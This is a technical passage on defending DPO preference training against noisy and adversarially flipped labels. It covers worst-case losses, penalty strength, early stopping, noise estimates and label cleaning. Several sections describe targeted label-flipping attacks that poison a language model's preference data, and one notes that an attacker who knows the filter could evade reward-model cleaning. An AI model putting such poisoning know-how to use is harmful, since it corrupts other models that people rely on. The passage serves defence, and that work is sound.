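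DPO-PRO, from *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), takes a worst-case approach to each pair's label but leaves the prompts and answers fixed. It starts from an estimate q of how often people prefer the first answer. It then trains against the least favourable probability p whose chi-squared divergence from q is at most ρ. For two outcomes, that condition is (p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q). Replacing q with p changes the expected loss by (q − p)z, so unless p reaches 0 or 1, the worst case adds

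√(ρq(1 − q)) · |z|.

This penalises the size of the margin, pulling it towards zero with constant strength and adding no curvature away from z = 0. If q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1, the policy learns a preference of 67% instead of 80%. If q = 0.6, the allowed range includes 50%, so the margin stays at zero and the policy learns nothing from the pair.

The added term disappears when q is 0 or 1, so DPO-PRO does not protect a dataset with one hard label per pair unless the developer can estimate probabilities from repeated votes or a separate model. It also cannot restore a reversed preference. If an attack changes q from 0.8 to 0.2, the policy still learns the wrong preference, though more weakly.

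### Matching the defence to the noise

The choice of defence depends mainly on whether flipped labels weaken the correct preferences or reverse them. The corrected loss and DR-DPO strengthen the signal in the labels, which helps if the signal is weak but correct and does harm if it is wrong. The quadratic penalty, WDPO and KLDPO weaken the signal. In the table, "untested" means that none of these experiments combined the defence with the penalty.

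| Suspected problem | Defence | Add the quadratic penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors, no sign of tampering | Plain DPO | No |
| Random flips at a roughly known rate | Corrected loss | No |
| Random flips at an unknown rate | Corrected loss with the rate tuned on checked labels, or DR-DPO if answer quality matters more than closeness to clean DPO | No |
| Errors that depend on visible features of the pair | FA-DPO | Untested |
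| Divided opinion, with several votes per pair | DPO-PRO | Untested |
| Flips concentrated on the most influential pairs | Trim-K | No |
| Targeted flips in about 5% of pairs | Plain DPO | No |
| Targeted flips in 20% of pairs or more | Keep the reference policy, or use Trim-K if training must go ahead | Yes, if training |
| Users whose preferences differ from the annotators' | KLDPO or WDPO | Untested, and both already hold the policy near the reference |

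## Setting the strength and deciding whether robustness is worth its cost

Yang and colleagues tested the penalty at one strength, λ = 0.001. On clean SHP labels, the policy moved a distance of about 3 with the penalty, compared with about 20 without it, so the penalty was heavy for that dataset. The same λ could have a negligible effect on a model with a different β, feature scale or training length, so each developer needs to find a suitable value by experiment.

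### A procedure for choosing λ

A developer can start the search for λ at the smallest second derivative of the loss measured along the training path. This value halves what the policy learns in the flattest direction and reduces learning by a smaller fraction in every other direction. The developer then tries values ten times larger and ten times smaller.

For a log-linear policy, the penalised solution always lies within √(0.278/λ) of the reference. If plain DPO moves the policy a distance D from the reference, any λ above 0.278/D² must shorten that movement. On SHP this threshold is about 0.0007, and a sensible sweep would be λ = 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01.

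Three measurements show what each λ does:

- **Distance from the reference**, as a share of the distance plain DPO moves on the same labels. A share near 100% means that λ is too weak, and a share near zero means that it is too strong.
- **Accuracy on trusted pairs**, which are pairs whose labels the developer has checked. This is the share of them on which the trained policy has a positive margin.
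- **Clean-data cost**, which is the gap between plain and regularised DPO when both train on checked labels. A few thousand pairs can give a rough figure, because the expected curvature of an averaged loss doesn't depend on the number of pairs. Chance errors are larger in a small dataset, though, and the penalty reduces them, so the test makes the penalty look somewhat better than it would on the full data.

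The developer then raises λ for as long as accuracy on the trusted set improves by more than chance would explain. If several values do equally well, the smallest is the safest because it does the least harm to rare preferences that a small trusted set can't measure.

### Why suspect labels can't choose λ

Developers usually tune a setting on held-out pairs from the same dataset. If someone has tampered with the dataset, the held-out labels probably contain the same errors.

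Random flips do limited harm here. If a policy's true accuracy is a and a fraction ρ of held-out labels is flipped, its measured accuracy is

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)a.

With 30% of labels flipped, policies with true accuracies of 70% and 75% score 58% and 60% against those labels. The better policy still scores higher, but detecting the smaller gap takes about six times as many pairs. The held-out loss is more misleading because it is lowest for a policy that reproduces the noisy labels.

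Targeted flips can reverse the recommendation. Suppose an attack lowers support for a feature from 90% to 20%. If the held-out labels carry the same attack, plain DPO has the lowest held-out loss because it learns the 20% preference exactly. Validation then favours no penalty, even though a penalty would reduce the damage. Validation on such labels can detect only chance variation in the training set, which justifies only a tiny λ on a dataset as large as SHP.

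A small trusted set avoids this problem. If two policies rank 100 of 1,000 trusted pairs differently, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about one percentage point, so a gap of three points is probably real. The trusted set can also show whether either policy beats the untrained reference.

Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that a few hundred pairs are enough to tune a defence. In their trimming tests, the assumed attack budget K that scored best on 500 held-out pairs also scored best on another 1,000 pairs in 31 of 36 cases. But only 15 of the 36 chosen budgets were as large as the true one, so a setting that works well can't be used to estimate how many labels are wrong. Their measure, closeness to the clean policy, gives a graded score for every pair, so a test that counts only right and wrong answers would need more pairs.

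A topic that makes up 1% of the data contributes about five pairs to a trusted set of 500, too few to measure accuracy on that topic reliably. Accuracy on pairs can also differ from the quality of generated answers. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, plain DPO's accuracy on clean pairs fell from 68.2% to 51.9%, close to guessing, as the share of flipped UltraFeedback labels rose from zero to 40%. Its win rate against the starting model fell to 56.4% at a flip rate of 20%, but rose back to 64.4% at 40%.

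### Early stopping and the length of training

Ending training early also keeps the policy near the reference. Along a direction with second derivative h, T steps of gradient descent with learning rate η complete a fraction of the clean movement equal to

1 − (1 − ηh)^T ≈ 1 − e^(−ηTh).

The penalty keeps h/(h + λ) of that movement. In flat directions, a short run of T steps at learning rate η keeps nearly the same fraction when λ = 1/(ηT), so it acts like a penalty of that strength. At the SHP learning rate of 0.25, stopping after 4,000 steps corresponds to λ = 0.001. The table compares early stopping with the penalty, treating h as constant.

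| Second derivative h | Movement kept with λ = 0.001 | Movement kept after 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 9% | 10% |

Early stopping adds less bias than a quadratic penalty in directions the data cover well, and about the same in flat directions. It also limits the effect of an attack, even where the loss has no curvature. For a convex loss and a suitable learning rate η, flipped labels that shift the average gradient by s move the policy by at most ηT‖s‖ in T steps.

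The learning rate and the number of steps are therefore part of the regularisation. Halving either one doubles the effective strength of early stopping. The full SHP run of 100,000 steps corresponds to a λ of 0.00004, so a much weaker penalty would not have had time to affect the result. With λ = 0.001, training is about 95% settled after 12,000 steps, and running it for longer changes little.

This is the main practical advantage of the penalty, since early stopping only works if training stops at the right moment. Hu and colleagues chose the epoch with the highest validation accuracy in their ten-class image experiments, which requires trustworthy validation labels. They also found that network weights moved further from their starting point as the share of wrong labels rose, so an unusually long distance might indicate wrong labels in a large network that can memorise them. In log-linear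 DPO, random flips shorten the movement instead, because 384 weights can't memorise 160,000 labels.

Some published DPO recipes use no parameter penalty. Fujisawa and colleagues trained their language models in 2025 with β = 0.1, three passes through the data and otherwise the default settings of the TRL training library, which include zero weight decay. The plain DPO runs by Yang and colleagues in 2026 also had no weight decay. These two examples don't establish what is typical, but a customary weight decay would make little difference at the small learning rates common in fine-tuning. In short runs like these, β and the length of training almost entirely determine how close the model stays to its starting point.

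### How many labels are wrong

A developer also needs to know how much noise to expect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of 5% to 20% for most human annotation. Estimates for particular datasets vary much more, partly because the methods measure different things.

Fujisawa and colleagues estimate the share of flipped labels with a method called Hölder-DPO, which needs no checked labels. It replaces the DPO loss with one that largely ignores labels the policy finds very unlikely. The strength with which a pair pushes its margin upwards becomes proportional to

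σ(z)^γ · (1 − σ(z))²,

where γ controls how strongly the method discounts unlikely labels. At the recommended γ = 2, a pair with a margin of −5 pushes less than a thousandth as hard as one with a margin of zero. In plain DPO it pushes about twice as hard.

Because the flipped pairs have little influence, the policy fits mainly the correctly labelled share of the data. The method estimates the size of that share by adding a scale factor ξ to the model. The best ξ has a closed form:

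ξ = (average of p_i^γ) / (sum of p_i^(1+γ)),

where p_i is the probability σ(z_i) that the policy gives to label i, rescaled so that all the p_i add up to 1. The estimated share of flipped labels is 1 − ξ. If the policy gives 80% of the labels the same high probability and the rest a probability of zero, ξ is 0.8 and the estimate is 20%. The method then flags that share of the pairs, starting with the least likely labels.

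To test the estimate, Fujisawa and colleagues flipped the labels on known shares of 10,000 pairs of film reviews written by GPT-2-large. The estimate was accurate up to a flip rate of 20% and too low beyond that. With 40% of labels flipped, the estimate was 24% at γ = 2 and 41% at γ = 6, so it depends on γ, which the developer has to choose. At γ = 2, 93% of the pairs the method flagged had in fact been flipped.

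The method estimated that about 25% of the original Anthropic HH labels were wrong, and the library that Pan and colleagues used flagged 39% of the same dataset. Neither figure is a count of mistakes. Fujisawa and colleagues read the flagged pairs and found many prompts that a model should refuse, where both answers often gave the requested information. Pairs whose answers are about equally good also raise the method's estimate. If a policy gives a probability of 0.9 to 80% of the labels and 0.5 to the rest, the formula gives an estimated error rate of 6% at γ = 2, even if no label is wrong.

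Some real labelling errors consistently favour one kind of answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several, such as a preference for longer answers or for confident wrong ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators' inconsistency had a directional bias in two datasets. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Accidental errors can therefore push a policy consistently in one direction, as an attacker's targeted flips do.

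Error rates can be much higher outside language tasks. In two robot-control datasets, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human labels contradicted the task's true reward in 55% and 60% of comparisons. When most labels are wrong, no setting of λ can recover the right preference from them.

### How likely is deliberate tampering?

Yang and colleagues review experiments, dating back to 2023, in which researchers changed a model's behaviour by adding poisoned comparisons to its preference data or flipping labels. They regard flipping as a practical threat because the attacker doesn't have to insert large numbers of new pairs. The researchers attacked their own models, so these experiments don't show how often anyone tampers with a real dataset. There appears to be no published estimate of that rate.

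The developer has to judge the probability of an attack from the circumstances, such as who could edit the labels and whether anyone would gain from changing the model. Two published figures can't be used to estimate it: the 30% flip rate in the SHP experiments, which Yang and colleagues chose as a stress test, and the estimate of 25% wrong labels in Anthropic HH, which ordinary disagreement could account for entirely.

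### The break-even probability

The measured divergences show how high that probability must be for the penalty to pay. Suppose the labels are either untouched or carry the 30% targeted attack, and let p be the probability of the attack. On untouched labels, the penalty adds 0.069 to the candidate-set KL. Under the attack, it saves 0.289 − 0.130 = 0.159. The penalty lowers the average score if

p × 0.159 > (1 − p) × 0.069,

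which requires p to be above 0.069/(0.069 + 0.159), or about 30%. If the flips instead fall on the most influential pairs, the saving is only 0.046 and the break-even probability rises to 60%. Under random flips the penalty makes the score worse, so no probability is high enough.

The calculation assumes only two possible datasets. If the alternative to an attack is 30% random flips instead of untouched labels, the penalty adds 0.046 and the threshold falls to 22%. The penalty's effect also depends on the size of the attack. In the smaller HH-RLHF experiment, it added 0.024 when 5% of labels carried targeted flips and subtracted 0.018 at 20%. If a developer was certain of an attack but unsure which of those sizes to expect, the penalty would be worth using only if the larger one had a probability of at least 57%.

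The thresholds also apply to only one value of λ. Clean DPO has the lowest possible score on untouched labels, so a weak penalty raises the score there only in proportion to λ². If an attack has pushed the policy past the reference, the penalty lowers the score in proportion to λ. The break-even probability therefore falls towards zero as λ shrinks, and a weak penalty can be worth adding when the risk is well below 30%, although it gives little protection. Yang and colleagues tested only one λ on these data, so their results don't show how quickly the threshold falls.

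A third option is to leave the reference policy untrained. Judging by the published results, it scores about 0.10 whatever the labels are. Regularised DPO averages 0.069 + 0.061p, which is lower than 0.10 only when p is below about 51%. At this λ, the penalty is therefore the best of the three options only when p is between about 30% and 51%. The upper limit is uncertain, because changing the reference's estimated score by 0.01 moves it by 16 percentage points.

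### Planning for the average or the worst case

Minimising the average makes sense for a developer who trains many models, because the gains and losses add up over time. But it requires a probability that nobody has measured. An attacker may also adapt to the defence, so even a good record of past attacks might not predict the next one.

Planning for the worst case does not require estimating the probability. The guarantees that Yang and colleagues prove hold for every set of up to K flips, including one chosen with full knowledge of the defence. But a developer who looks only at the worst score, and so ignores what training achieves when the labels are correct, would choose not to train at all. The reference model scores about 0.10 whatever the labels, while regularised DPO can score as badly as 0.130 and plain DPO as badly as 0.289.

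One compromise is to pick the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between a choice's score and the best score available on the same labels. Plain DPO has no regret on untouched labels but a regret of 0.189 under the targeted attack. The reference has a regret of 0.10 on untouched labels and none under the attack. Regularised DPO has regrets of 0.069 and 0.030, so its largest regret is the smallest of the three. This is the best argument for the penalty when the developer can't quantify the risk.

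### When one outcome matters far more

Candidate-set KL counts a loss of fluency and a dangerous change of behaviour on the same scale. A developer may care much more about the damage an attack causes, for example in a model that gives medical advice. Multiplying all scores under the attack by a weight w changes the break-even probability to

0.069/(0.069 + 0.159w).

The table gives the best choice for several weights, again taking the reference's score as 0.10.

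| Weight on attack damage | Plain DPO | Regularised DPO | Keep the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 30% | 30% to 51% | above 51% |
| 10 | below 4% | 4% to 9% | above 9% |
| 100 | below 0.4% | 0.4% to 1% | above 1% |

Higher stakes make the penalty worthwhile at much lower probabilities, but they also strengthen the case for not training on the suspect data. The calculation assumes that harm grows in proportion to KL divergence. If the harm comes from a single behaviour that the model either has or lacks, halving the divergence may not prevent it, and only a direct test for that behaviour shows whether the penalty helps.

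### When cleaning is the better use of money

Cleaning the labels can reduce the risk without weakening every preference. Yeh and Li compared 13 automatic cleaning methods by training Llama3-8B with DPO on four datasets. The most reliable method removed a pair if more than half of six public reward models scored the rejected response above the preferred one. This filtering raised the average score from a separate reward model on all four datasets, for example from 6.00 to 7.29 on Anthropic HH.

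How a developer treats the suspect pairs is as important as finding them. When Yeh and Li reversed the labels of these pairs instead of removing them, the score fell below that of uncleaned data on three of the four datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF it dropped from 6.32 to 3.18, whereas removal raised it to 8.48. Removal also worked for Fujisawa and colleagues. On Anthropic HH, plain DPO trained without the flagged pairs beat the robust loss, Hölder-DPO, trained on the full dataset.

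Neither study tested cleaning against an attacker who knew the filter, and such an attacker could flip the labels of pairs on which the reward models disagree. Checking labels by hand is harder to evade but expensive for a whole dataset, so it is sensible to start with a random sample. If careful checkers normally disagree with 10% of the labels, flipping 30% of all labels raises disagreement to 34%, which a check of 200 pairs would detect. If they normally disagree with 40%, the same attack raises disagreement only to 46%, and detecting it reliably takes about 1,000 pairs and a good estimate of the normal rate.

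A developer who checks a random sample of labels would probably miss an attack on a narrow topic. If someone reverses 70% of the labels on a topic that makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 1,000 pairs would contain about seven flipped pairs. A sample of 100 pairs from that topic would contain about 70, so the developer should sample sensitive topics separately.
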